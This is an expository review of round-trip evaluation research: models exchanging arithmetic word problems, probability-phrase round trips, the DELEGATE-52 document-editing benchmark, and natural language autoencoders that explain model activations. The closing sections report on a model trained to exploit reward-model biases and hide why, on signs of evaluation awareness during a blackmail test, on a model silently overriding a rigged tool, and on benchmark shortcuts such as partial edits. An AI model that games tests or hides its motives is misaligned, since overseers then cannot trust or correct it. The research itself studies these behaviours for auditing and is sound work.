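Suau and colleagues had each of their 16 models read every model's word problems, whereas earlier round trips on code mostly used the same model for both steps. Their 2,450 arithmetic expressions each contain two to eight operations, nested two to six levels deep. For example, (A + B) × C has two levels because the addition is inside the multiplication.

The writer turns an expression into a story of two or three sentences on a given theme, such as baking, and keeps the letters as placeholders. The reader receives only the story and writes the expression it describes. A mathematics program checks whether the two expressions are equivalent, so B + A counts as correct if the original was A + B.

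The filter against mathematical notation, which Suau and colleagues call the leakage guard, rejects any story with a plus, multiplication or division sign next to a letter or number, or with a bracket next to a letter. Separate checks reject stories that omit a letter or get stuck in repetition. All rejected stories count as failures. Only 20% of the stories from the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, passed the leakage guard, compared with well over 90% for most of the other models.

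The guard allows "A - B" because a minus sign looks like a hyphen, and blocking it would reject many ordinary phrases. It also can't stop a writer from reciting the expression in words, as in "add A to B, then multiply the result by C", which is like describing code line by line. Stories with more words such as "sum", "divided" and "remaining" were easier to turn back into the right expression. A high score therefore shows that the wording preserved the expression's structure, but not that the writer turned it into a sensible story.

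### The communication matrix

The table shows results for five of the 16 models, with one column for each writer and one row for each reader. Each cell gives the percentage of all 2,450 expressions that the reader recovered.

| Reader | Gemma-3-27B writes | Claude Haiku 4.5 writes | GPT-5 writes | Gemini-3-Flash writes | Gemini-3.1-Pro writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 4.3 | 54.5 | 56.3 | 46.3 | 64.8 |
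| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.6 | 59.6 | 79.1 | 56.3 | 82.5 |
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 64.7 | 91.3 | 64.5 | 88.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 4.4 | 62.5 | 89.3 | 60.6 | 88.9 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 4.4 | 62.9 | 92.9 | 62.4 | 88.7 |

The grid shows that Gemma reads fairly well but writes very badly, since even the best readers recovered at most 4.6% of its expressions. Testing it only on its own stories, where it scored 4.3%, would have suggested that it was very bad at both.

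The grid is also a test of whether models write in private codes that only they understand. GPT-5 recovered more from Haiku's stories than Haiku did, and the best result, 92.9%, came from Gemini-3.1-Pro reading GPT-5's stories. If the models had used private codes, each would have done best with its own stories. Whether the writer and reader belonged to the same model family also did little to predict success.

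Suau and colleagues say that the best pair combines the strongest writer with the strongest reader. But by their averages, Gemini-3.1-Pro is the best writer and GPT-5 the best reader, and that pair scored 88.5%. The averages cover all 16 readers, including weak ones that did better on Gemini's stories than on GPT-5's.

The results by nesting depth give a better explanation. Gemini-3.1-Pro recovered slightly more expressions from its own stories than from GPT-5's at four levels of nesting (96.1% against 93.7%) and at five (96.3% against 93.3%). At six levels, it recovered only 68.0% from its own stories, against 90.3% from GPT-5's. GPT-5's advantage as a writer for Gemini therefore comes almost entirely from the most deeply nested expressions. Gemini also read GPT-5's stories slightly better than GPT-5 did, which accounts for the last 1.6 points.

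The shape of an expression mattered as well as its depth. Among expressions of equal depth, those with more nesting on the right tended to score lower. An expression like ((A + B) × C) − D can become a story in which one thing happens after another. A − (B × (C + D)) is harder to turn into a story because the writer has to explain an inner calculation before finishing the outer one.

### Assigning the blame

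Suppose the expression is A − (B + C), and the writer produces this story: "A baker had A loaves. She sold B in the morning and baked C more in the afternoon. How many were left?" A good reader will answer A − B + C, so the round trip fails even though the reader made no mistake.

With one reader, someone would have to check the story by hand to tell whether the writer described the wrong calculation or the reader misread it. Suau and colleagues attribute the error to the writer only when none of the 16 readers recovers the original expression. If nearly all the readers return A − B + C, the story is probably clear but describes the wrong calculation.

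Agreement among readers is thus evidence of what a message means to them, not of whether it is true of the input. All 16 readers could agree on the baker's story, and it would still be wrong. Because they learned from similar text, they could also all misread a message in the same way, and the rule would then wrongly attribute the error to the writer. A person could check how often this happens by reading a sample of the unanimous failures.

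Writers caused 73.6% of failures, but that share depends heavily on the choice of writers as well as on the number of readers. Based on the averages in the full grid, the 12 open models wrote the stories in about 84% of all failed trips, and no reader could interpret many of those stories correctly. When frontier models wrote the stories, readers caused between 60% and 97% of the failures.

To measure the readers' own errors, the researchers replaced the stories with exact notations that computers use for nested expressions. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models then recovered 85% to 88% of the expressions, compared with 51% to 70% from stories written by frontier models.

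Suau and colleagues made the writing task harder by turning off the models' extended reasoning and limiting each explanation to three sentences, even though 61% of the expressions had seven or eight operations. The scores are therefore a poor estimate of how well models could explain arithmetic with extended reasoning and more space.

Writing also improved quickly with practice. After training on about 3,600 examples with the same operations but different letters and numbers, all ten open models in this experiment wrote better stories than Gemini-3.1-Pro did without this training. Separate training on invented operations on coloured objects, with no arithmetic, improved nine of the ten writers by 3.3 to 16.6 points when models without this training read their stories. Those readers could not have learned a convention from the training, so the stories themselves must have become clearer.

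### Turning numbers into words

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* uses a much simpler message. A model turns a number from 0 to 100 into a phrase such as "unlikely", then turns the phrase back into a number in a separate query, without seeing the original. The score is the average distance between the two numbers, so lower is better.

The average error of 25 points that comes from always answering 50 is easy to derive. If the original numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, half of them lie below 50 and half above. In each half, the distance from 50 is spread evenly between 0 and 50, so it averages 25. More generally, always answering c gives an average error of

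(c² + (100 − c)²) / 200

which is 50 when c is 0 or 100, and reaches its lowest value, 25, when c is 50. Guessing a random number each time is worse, with an average error of 33.3. A test that used random guessing as its baseline would therefore give some credit to a model that had merely learned to answer 50.

Of the 19 models, GPT-5.5 had the lowest average error, at 4.5 points, followed by GPT-5 at 4.6. Claude Opus 4.5 had 6.6. The four models that failed to beat 25 were Qwen-14B (26.3), GPT-5.4 nano (26.8), Mistral-7B (27.0) and Llama3-8B (27.7). Size seems to matter, since GPT-5.4 mini, a larger model than nano, had an error of 9.0.

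The four models that failed had errors close to 25, the expected error from always answering 50. But the researchers used only 30 random numbers, repeated five times each, and for a sample that small, the error from always answering 50 typically differs from 25 by two or three points. A fair comparison would use the error from always answering 50 on the same 30 numbers, which might be a little higher or lower than these models' errors.

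An error above 25 also doesn't mean that the model ignored the phrase. A model could understand every phrase but sometimes reverse the scale, so that 10 becomes "very unlikely" and returns as 90. A reversed answer is off by 50 points on average. If the model reverses half of its answers and gets the rest exactly right, its average error is 25, the same as always answering 50. GPT-5.4 nano seems to have had this kind of problem. When asked in another test to explain what probability "impossible" meant, it sometimes answered near 0, sometimes 50 and at least once 90.

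To test whether inaccurate answers still carried information about the original numbers, the researchers randomly shuffled each model's answers among those numbers 5,000 times. If the answers carried no information, shuffling should make little difference. For Mistral-7B, about 10% of the shuffles did at least as well as the real pairing, so its answers may have been unrelated to the numbers. For GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen-14B, almost none did, so their answers carried some information despite the large errors.

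A low error shows only that a model is self-consistent. A model that converted 90% to "unlikely" and "unlikely" back to 90% would have zero error. The researchers also compared the numbers the models gave for 11 common expressions with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and their numbers were close to people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". But the models put "possible" at about 51% on average, while people put it at about 37%. A model could therefore convert 51% to "possible" and back without error, even though a typical human reader would take the word to mean a number 14 points lower.

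## Editing documents and undoing the edits

A treasurer asks an AI system to split an organisation's ledger into one file per spending category, and later asks it to merge the files back into a single ledger in date order. If the system makes no mistakes, the merged ledger will match the original, which a program can check. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) adapted this idea from back-translation to create DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that tests how well documents survive long stretches of work that nobody checks.

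The ledger is a real one from the non-profit Hack Club. Other edits convert its amounts to euros or split it by who received the money, and each comes with an instruction to reverse it. The model carries out every step in a fresh session, so it can't see the original ledger when it merges the files. The instructions don't mention that an edit will be undone, so the model isn't prompted to leave clues for the next step.

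### Making an edit reversible

Many ordinary edits destroy information. If a model sorts the sections of a report alphabetically, nobody can restore the old order from the result. Laban and colleagues therefore often tell the model to record such details in a separate file, much as StegoGAN gives place names a separate channel. They leave out requests like "improve the writing style", which have no definite reverse.

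The benchmark covers 52 kinds of document, including recipes, subtitles, crystallography files, sheet music and Python code. It has 310 work environments, each built around a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens with 5 to 10 pairs of edits. The model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that it doesn't need, as it might in an office.

Failure to restore the original document counts against a model only if a perfect restoration was possible. Laban and colleagues tried all 2,125 pairs of edits with two models, examined the pairs on which both scored below 80%, and rewrote or deleted those with faulty instructions. This would catch a badly flawed pair, but one that always loses a few per cent could remain. A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News regretted that the study had no human baseline. A careful person's results would have provided a comparison for the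 models and shown how much of each document anyone could recover.

In a small side experiment with photographs, one edit replaced the chicken in a picture with salmon, and the next session had to put the chicken back without having seen it. The best image models scored about 30% after ten round trips. Laban and colleagues conclude that such models aren't ready for delegated work, but some of the loss was unavoidable because even a perfect model would have had to guess what the original chicken looked like.

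### A separate measure for each kind of document

Laban and colleagues wrote a separate scoring program for each of the 52 kinds of document, because the number of characters changed is a poor measure of damage. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 alters one character and ruins the recipe, while changing it to 0.2 kilograms alters more characters and does no harm. The recipe program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and compares each with the original, ignoring the order of the ingredients. Ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score, and tips count for 20%.

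They checked every program by deleting parts of a document. Removing 3 of 12 entries, for example, had to lower the score to 75% or less. The score may fall further, so a score of 75% doesn't necessarily mean a quarter of the content is missing.

They then used 9,851 reconstructed documents to test whether a general measure would have done as well as the specialised scores. Because very short or very long reconstructions are easy to mark down, they also looked separately at the about 4,600 whose length was within 20% of the original's. On these harder cases, the best general method was to have GPT 5.4 rate how closely the two documents matched in meaning. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.474 with the specialised scores. Squaring this gives 0.22, the basis for the claim that general measures capture at most 25% of the variance. On the full sample, the correlation was 0.634, or about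 40% of the variance.

These figures are based on the assumption that the specialised scores are correct. A low correlation by itself shows only that the two methods disagree, and human ratings of the same documents would help determine which is better. But the pattern of disagreement favours the specialised programs. The AI judge tended to give high marks to documents that looked much like the original but contained serious errors, and a program that compares every quantity is better at catching such errors.

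### Ten round trips in a row

Laban and colleagues chained ten round trips, each starting from the output of the last. If x₀ is the original document, and Fₖ and Bₖ are the forward and backward steps of trip k, then

xₖ = Bₖ(Fₖ(xₖ₋₁)), and the score after k trips = sim(x₀, xₖ)

Every comparison is with the original document, so damage from an early round trip still counts at the end. The model works through all the available edits in random order before repeating any.

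The 19 models date from early 2026 or before, and current ones would probably lose less. OpenAI's best score rose from 14.7% with GPT 4o to 71.5% with GPT 5.4, released 16 months later. The table gives average scores for six of the models. Its last column shows how often a document had at least one critical failure, meaning a single round trip that lowered its score by 10 points or more.

| Model | After 1 trip | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 | Documents with a critical failure |
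|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 91.4 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 86.8 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 85.4 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 83.0 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 71.6 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 23.9 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The best three models lost about 25 points on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a kind of document if it still scores at least 98% after ten round trips. Python was the only kind for which most models, 17 of the 19, were ready. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready for 11 of the 52 kinds.

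Individual documents usually came through several round trips almost intact and then lost a lot at once, although the averages suggest steady wear. Critical failures accounted for at least 80% of the total loss for every model. Missing content made up 70% to 73% of the damage for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, the two weakest models, but only 22% to 27% for the two Claude models. The rest of the Claude models' damage was content that was still there but wrong, which is harder to notice because the document doesn't get shorter.

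### One trip and ten

GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip, at 91.5% and 91.1%. If each had kept the same share of the document on every trip, they would have ended at

0.915¹⁰ ≈ 41% and 0.911¹⁰ ≈ 39%

GPT 5 ended at 48.3% and Kimi at 64.1%. Both scores were higher than steady compounding predicts, Kimi's by 25 points. After the first trip, GPT 5 had been slightly ahead and had fewer critical failures (14.9% of documents, compared with 18.5% for Kimi). Kimi pulled ahead during the next two trips.

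Laban and colleagues conclude that short tests don't always predict performance on long work. This holds for models with similar early scores, since six models scored between 90.8% and 92.7% after one round trip but between 48.3% and 66.1% after ten. One round trip still gives a good overall ranking. The rank correlation between scores after one trip and after ten, calculated from their results for all 19 models, is 0.97, though it is this high partly because the models' scores vary widely. One trip would be enough to choose between GPT 4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example.

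One round trip also doesn't reliably predict how much a model will lose, partly because the loss depends on which edits come next. In a separate experiment on one environment for each of 50 kinds of document, GPT 5.4 ended at 66.9% when the edits varied and at 87.1% when it repeated one edit ten times. Laban and colleagues suggest that a model settles into a stable cycle when it repeats an edit. For example, if a model drops the comments when it splits a ledger, it can't lose them again by repeating the split, but it may damage something else when it converts the currency. A benchmark that repeated a single edit would have made these models look much more reliable than they are.

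Longer work continued to do damage, though more slowly. After 50 round trips, GPT 5.4's average was 58.7%.

### Whether the models made the edits

A model that returned every document unchanged would score 100%. So would one that added the requested version below the original and later deleted it. To rule out the second trick, Laban and colleagues accept only edits that change the existing text, not ones that merely add to it. They also list the assumptions that the method depends on:

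- Each step depends only on the current document and instruction.
- The model really tries to make the edit.
- The edit transforms the content.
- The edits can come in any order without interfering with one another.
- Mistakes in the forward step survive the backward step.

Using fresh sessions and choosing the edits carefully prevents most of these problems. Checks were still needed to establish whether the models attempted the edits and whether their mistakes remained after the edits were undone.

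For the first of those checks, GPT 5.4 classified each attempt into one of eight categories, such as "fully executed", "superficial attempt" and "not executed", based on the instruction and the document before and after the edit. This measured whether the tested model had attempted the edit, not whether the result was correct. The sample contained 12,409 steps from all the models and five score ranges.

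Models attempted at least part of the edit in 93.8% of steps. In only 3.0% of steps did they return the input unchanged, produce nothing or write something unrelated. When the returned document scored below 20%, models had still attempted at least part of the edit in 82.3% of steps, so most of the worst results came from failed attempts rather than refusals or empty answers.

However, models only partially attempted 16.7% of the steps. Among round trips that scored 98% or more, where a shortcut would inflate the results most, the share was 9.5%. A model that converts only half of a ledger's amounts to euros has less to convert back, so it earns its high score on an easier task than the one it was given. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may therefore be slightly too high.

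### Mistakes that merging removes

The assumption that mistakes remain after an edit is undone is harder to defend, because undoing the edit can itself remove some of them. Suppose that, when splitting a ledger by category, the model puts a payment for pizza in the travel file instead of the food file. If the payment's own text is unchanged, merging the files by date returns it to its proper place and restores the original ledger. Laban and colleagues argue that a model is very unlikely to make an error in one direction and exactly the opposite error in the other, but this mistake disappears without a second error.

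Even with just six payments and three categories, there are 3⁶, or 729, ways to sort the payments into files. Only one is correct, but all 729 merge into the same ledger. The score can show whether a payment was lost or altered, but it can't distinguish a perfect classification from a random one.

Manual inspection showed that low scores reflected real damage, which is evidence against false alarms. Finding missed errors would require reading the split files behind some of the high scores. Laban and colleagues say that the score measures how well content is preserved, not the quality of any one edit. The treasurer cares about the split files because she would never ask for the merge in ordinary work.

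Laban and colleagues suggest that developers could also train models on the benchmark, but warn that a model might learn to leave documents unchanged or to store copies of the originals. The separate files that make some edits reversible would be a convenient place to store a copy. The researchers recommend also rewarding the model for following the instruction.

### Tools and automatic checks

In the main experiment, the model had to write out the whole edited document, so it could damage passages unrelated to the edit. Laban and colleagues also gave four OpenAI models tools to read and write files and run Python. All four did worse with the tools. GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%, and GPT 4.1's from 49.5% to 40.4%.

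This was the most disputed result. In the Hacker News discussion *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the commenter simonw objected that reading a file and writing it out again is the same risky procedure with an extra step. Good coding agents have commands that replace or insert a few words and leave the rest of the file alone. The models could have written Python to do this, but even GPT 5.4 used code for only 45% of its edits.

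Better editing commands would surely help with small corrections, but it is less clear how much they would help with splitting a ledger, which moves nearly every line. Another commenter in the Hacker News thread, who develops coding agents, doubted that replacing short passages is more accurate than rewriting the file. A third reported that Claude Code loses comments when it moves part of a function to another file, and wanted a cut-and-paste tool so that the text wouldn't pass through the model. Such a tool would suit the ledger better than search-and-replace.

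Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the research team's reply to the debate, accepts that the tool setup was simpler than those in commercial products. It adds that such products can reduce the damage with verification and specialised tools, but gives no figures. *DocOps* (2026), a later benchmark of 210 document-editing tasks, is some evidence that better tools don't remove the problem. It tested agents in several setups and checked the edited files directly, without a round trip. Performance still fell substantially when tasks required agents to track many dependent steps.

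Danjou's *The Hidden Corruption Tax of AI Delegation* recommends the automatic checks that programmers already run on one another's work. Many of these look for malformed files, so they would catch a missing bracket but not a wrong quantity, such as 800 grams of butter. A check written for the task can catch more errors. After the ledger is split, for example, a short program could confirm that the number of payments and their total are unchanged. It would detect a missing payment, but not one placed in the wrong file, such as the pizza in the travel file.

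### Slips or misunderstandings

An experiment with document length gives the clearest evidence about the cause. Laban and colleagues took five documents from different fields, including a calendar and a playlist, each about 10,000 tokens long, and made shorter versions by removing entries. GPT 5.4 then made the same edits to every version. After ten round trips, it scored 91.4% on the 1,000-token documents and 59.9% on the 10,000-token ones.

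The instructions were the same for short and long documents, so a model that had misunderstood "split by category" should have failed on the short ones too. The model seems to have known what to do but made more mistakes when there was more to do. Removing the irrelevant documents in the main experiment also raised GPT 5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%, although the task was the same. Both results suggest that much of the loss comes from unreliable execution.

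Some of the loss may still come from poor understanding. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, edits that involved classifying content or splitting and merging files tended to score lower than those that only manipulated strings. Edits that needed one kind of operation averaged 94.0%, and those that needed five kinds averaged 82.6%. But no single kind of operation had a correlation with score stronger than 0.08, and an edit with five kinds of operation also gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

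The strong results on Python are ambiguous too. Models have been trained on a lot of code, which may have given them a better grasp of how a program fits together. GPT 5.2 also did better on repetitive documents than on ordinary prose, and repetition makes a text easier to reproduce whether or not the model understands it. A commenter on Hacker News wondered whether the Python scoring program was more lenient. Running the original and returned programs on the same tests would help answer that.

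When a model makes a single mistake, such as filing the pizza under travel, asking it about that payment alone could distinguish the two explanations. If it answers that the payment was for food, the misfiling was a slip. If it answers that the payment was for travel, it misread the ledger, and the merged copy will still be perfect.

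## Explaining a model's internal states in words and rebuilding them

Someone who doubts a translation can ask a bilingual friend, and the treasurer can open the split files. No one can check a description of a language model's internal state this way, because no one can read the state itself. Researchers have therefore used round trips to score such descriptions and to train the models that write them.

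### Numbers that nobody can read

A language model splits text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers, often thousands of them. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts it using the lists for earlier tokens. Researchers call the list for one token at one layer an activation. By the middle layers, an activation can hold information about the whole text so far and about what the model may write next. Researchers can copy every number exactly, but the numbers have no labels explaining what they represent.

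Several older tools extract part of the meaning of a model's activations. A linear probe is a simple formula trained on labelled examples to detect one property, such as whether a text is in the past tense. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into a fixed set of features, which researchers have to interpret. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes language models that answer questions about activations in plain English, but they are trained on examples whose answers are already known. Researchers using a probe or an oracle also have to think of the right question.

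Tools that explain a model's internal states in words matter more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. A supervisor who reads only the model's output will miss that unwritten reasoning.

### From an activation to words and back

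*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) proposes a method that needs neither labels nor questions. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models that both start as copies of the model under study. The forward model receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The backward model reads only the explanation and produces a list of numbers meant to match the original activation.

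If h is the original activation, z the explanation and B(z) the rebuilt activation, training reduces

loss = E[ ‖h − B(z)‖² ]

The expression inside the brackets is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two lists. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1.

In each round of training, the forward step writes several explanations of each activation. The backward step learns to predict the activations from these explanations, while the forward step learns to favour explanations that led to smaller errors. A penalty for straying from the forward step's starting point helps keep the text fluent.

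The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − loss / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

Here h̄ is the average activation. A backward step that ignored the explanation could do no better than output h̄ every time, which gives an FVE of 0, so the measure already includes the no-message baseline. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. If always outputting h̄ leaves an error of 0.5 and using the explanations reduces it to 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

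Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plainer account of the same work, explains that the researchers use a round trip because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so they can't compare an explanation with the truth. Instead, they treat an explanation as good if the activation can be rebuilt from it. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the loss requires the explanation to be readable, or even related to the activation's content. The two steps are also trained together, and joint training is how CycleGAN's generators came to share a hidden code.

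### Starting from Claude's guesses

Plain copies of the model couldn't do the task. The forward step had never been given an activation in place of a word, so it produced nonsense. The researchers therefore trained both steps on summaries first. They cut off texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each text up to the cut. The forward step learned to write the summary from the activation at the cut, and the backward step learned to predict the activation from the summary.

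The instructions to Claude asked for more than a summary. They told it to list the four or five features that a language model would be "thinking about" when the text broke off. The explanations therefore start out as one model's guesses about what another model is doing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that this inevitably introduces unknown biases, which they didn't study carefully. (*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* later tested how much the guesses matter.)

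The warm start usually gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and training on the reconstruction error raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the training steps raised the FVE by roughly the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

In early experiments without a warm start, the explanations in some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up, so the score can rise without the explanations being readable, let alone true. With the warm start, the explanations kept the form of Claude's summaries, short paragraphs with bold headings, throughout training. Their readability therefore comes largely from the warm start and the penalty for moving away from it.

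### Chalnev's version

Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method and described it in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed something similar in 2023. Chalnev trained both steps on a middle layer of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The rebuilt activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 means that two activations point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated.

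A cosine similarity of 0.8 doesn't show how much better a reconstruction is than always answering with the average activation. For two vectors of length 1, it means a squared distance of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the average activation would give a squared error of 1, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.4/1 = 0.6. If the activations are similar enough that the average gives an error of only 0.5, the FVE is 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2.

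Chalnev also found that 95.7% of rebuilt activations were closer to their own originals than to any of 999 others. Chalnev takes this mostly as a sign that the cycle works, not that the descriptions are good. The explanations often got the kind of event right but the details wrong. For a story in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one explanation had Sarah giving away marbles. Such an explanation is enough to distinguish the right activation from 999 unrelated ones. This is Denamganaï's earliest example of explanations that identify an activation without describing it.

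For six yes-or-no questions, Chalnev compared linear probes with answers that GPT-5 gave after reading the explanations. The table gives the share of correct answers when both methods used the activation at the last token.

| Question | Linear probe | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Is the person in this biography a man or a woman? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Is it about sport? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
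| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Which language is it in? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The probes scored higher than the explanations in every comparison. On the language question the explanations did no better than chance, although training on texts in several languages raised their score to 78.5%. The probes had the advantage of training on labelled examples of what they were looking for, but their results still show that the activations contained facts that the explanations left out.

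Chalnev also tested arithmetic, taking activations from just after expressions such as "4 * 7 =" and looking for the answer in the explanations. When the answer had two digits, a probe always found the first digit. The explanations never contained the full answer in 50 attempts, and they had the right first digit 52% of the time. Some of those matches must be luck, because the explanations mostly mentioned 5, 10, 12 or 15 whatever the problem was.

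An explanation can also contain information that the activation didn't hold. If the forward step can infer the original text from the activation, it may solve the problem itself and include the answer in the explanation. A reader can't distinguish this from a correct reading of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list the same weakness, since the forward step is a full language model and can make inferences beyond what the activation holds.

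### Whether training makes explanations more useful

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether explanations improve along with the FVE, using five tests in which they knew something the activation ought to contain. For example, if a conversation makes a user's gender or occupation clear, a grader can check whether it can be inferred from the explanation. Scores on all five rose during training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

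Some gains were small. Opus 4.6's score on the Classification test rose only from 83% to 86%, so the warm start had probably supplied most of what that test needed. The researchers also point out that a language model given the full text would do well on all five tests. The tests are useful for comparing stages of training, but they don't show that the explanations reveal anything a reader of the text couldn't work out.

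The FVE is also a poor guide for comparing models. Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three throughout, yet its explanations did best on four of the five tests. The three target models differ in many ways, so we can't tell why from this comparison.

### Russian replies and a rigged tool

Cases where an explanation led to something people could check provide better evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, even before the word "vodka" in the user's message. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

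They then examined five such conversations, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the eventual language appeared in the explanations well in advance, and other foreign languages hardly ever appeared. The model seemed to treat the user as someone whose real first language wasn't English. This suggested that some training examples might pair a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

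This is strong evidence, because the faulty data existed whether or not the explanations were right. Explanations also helped the researchers trace a second unusual behaviour back to the training data. But these are only two successes, and the paper doesn't report how many hypotheses led nowhere. An activation oracle could have answered the question "Does the model think the user is Russian?", but only if someone had thought to ask it. The question would also have hinted at the answer, whereas the forward step had no such hint.

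In another case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the explanations, it had worked out 491 before it called the tool and went back to that number when it replied.

The researchers compared this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. The graph also showed an early answer ending in 91, which influenced the reply more than the tool's result did, so the two methods agreed about the arithmetic. The explanations also contained words about deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The graph doesn't confirm this conclusion, which is the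 one a supervisor would care about most.

### Editing an explanation to change the output

If an explanation describes something the model uses, changing the explanation should make it possible to change what the model does. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the explanation at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit. The model's next line ended in "a starving rabbit". They then edited the explanation so that it described a mouse, a house and some cheese, and passed both versions through the backward step. With Δ for the difference between the two rebuilt activations, they changed the model's own activation to

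h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the push. When the push was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The model under study was never trained with the two steps, so its response is a fairly independent check on the explanation's wording, although the backward step began as a copy of that model. The response suggests that "mouse" in an explanation means roughly what it means in English. But pushing the model towards mice might make it mention a mouse whatever it had planned, so the experiment is weaker evidence that the original explanation was true.

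A second experiment addresses part of this objection. The researchers asked the model for a random odd number, with a system prompt saying that even numbers earned a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and shifted the activation accordingly, odd answers became much more common. The edit mentions a penalty for even numbers but doesn't directly supply the new answer. However, the model's behaviour in this setting depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

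### Signs that a model recognises a test

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well because it has recognised the test. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and in one transcript its written reasoning expressed no suspicion. Yet one explanation of its internal states read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

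To measure this more widely, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and had an AI grader read the explanations. They counted a response if at least one of the 50 explanations referred to an evaluation. Anthropic reports that this happened on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and on 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations.

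The rule makes false alarms add up. If the grader wrongly flagged just one explanation in 1,000, it would flag

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

of all responses. The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that such errors are rarer than that, at least there. The researchers also tried to change how strongly the model would suspect a test. Pushing its activations towards or away from "this is a test" raised or lowered the measured rate. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic never raised it in 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were within chance.

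These results support using the rate to compare one test with another, which is all the researchers recommend. They don't show whether the model under study had recognised the test, because an activation may carry enough of a chemistry question for the forward step to infer on its own that the question looks like a benchmark. The measure can also miss suspicion. In the blackmail test, it detected less suspicion than the model openly wrote, and even explanations of tokens next to a written suspicion contained no mention of it.

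### The auditing benchmark

Anthropic also has a test in which the correct answer is known, because its researchers created the behaviour to be explained. They trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score responses during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide why it did so. An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the common cause of the odd behaviour.

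With explanations but no access to the training data, the auditor succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time. Without explanations, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found explanations that linked this to known reward-model biases. The explanations helped the auditor find the reason behind odd behaviours, but didn't help it find significantly more of them.

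A fourfold improvement is substantial, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time under favourable conditions. The researchers had trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a later layer, the explanations mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them. In a real audit, the auditor would not know in advance which layer to choose.

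The forward step also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had learned about the invented study too. It may sometimes have named the study based on that training rather than on the activation. The clue would help an auditor either way, but this possibility makes the benchmark weaker evidence that explanations describe activations.

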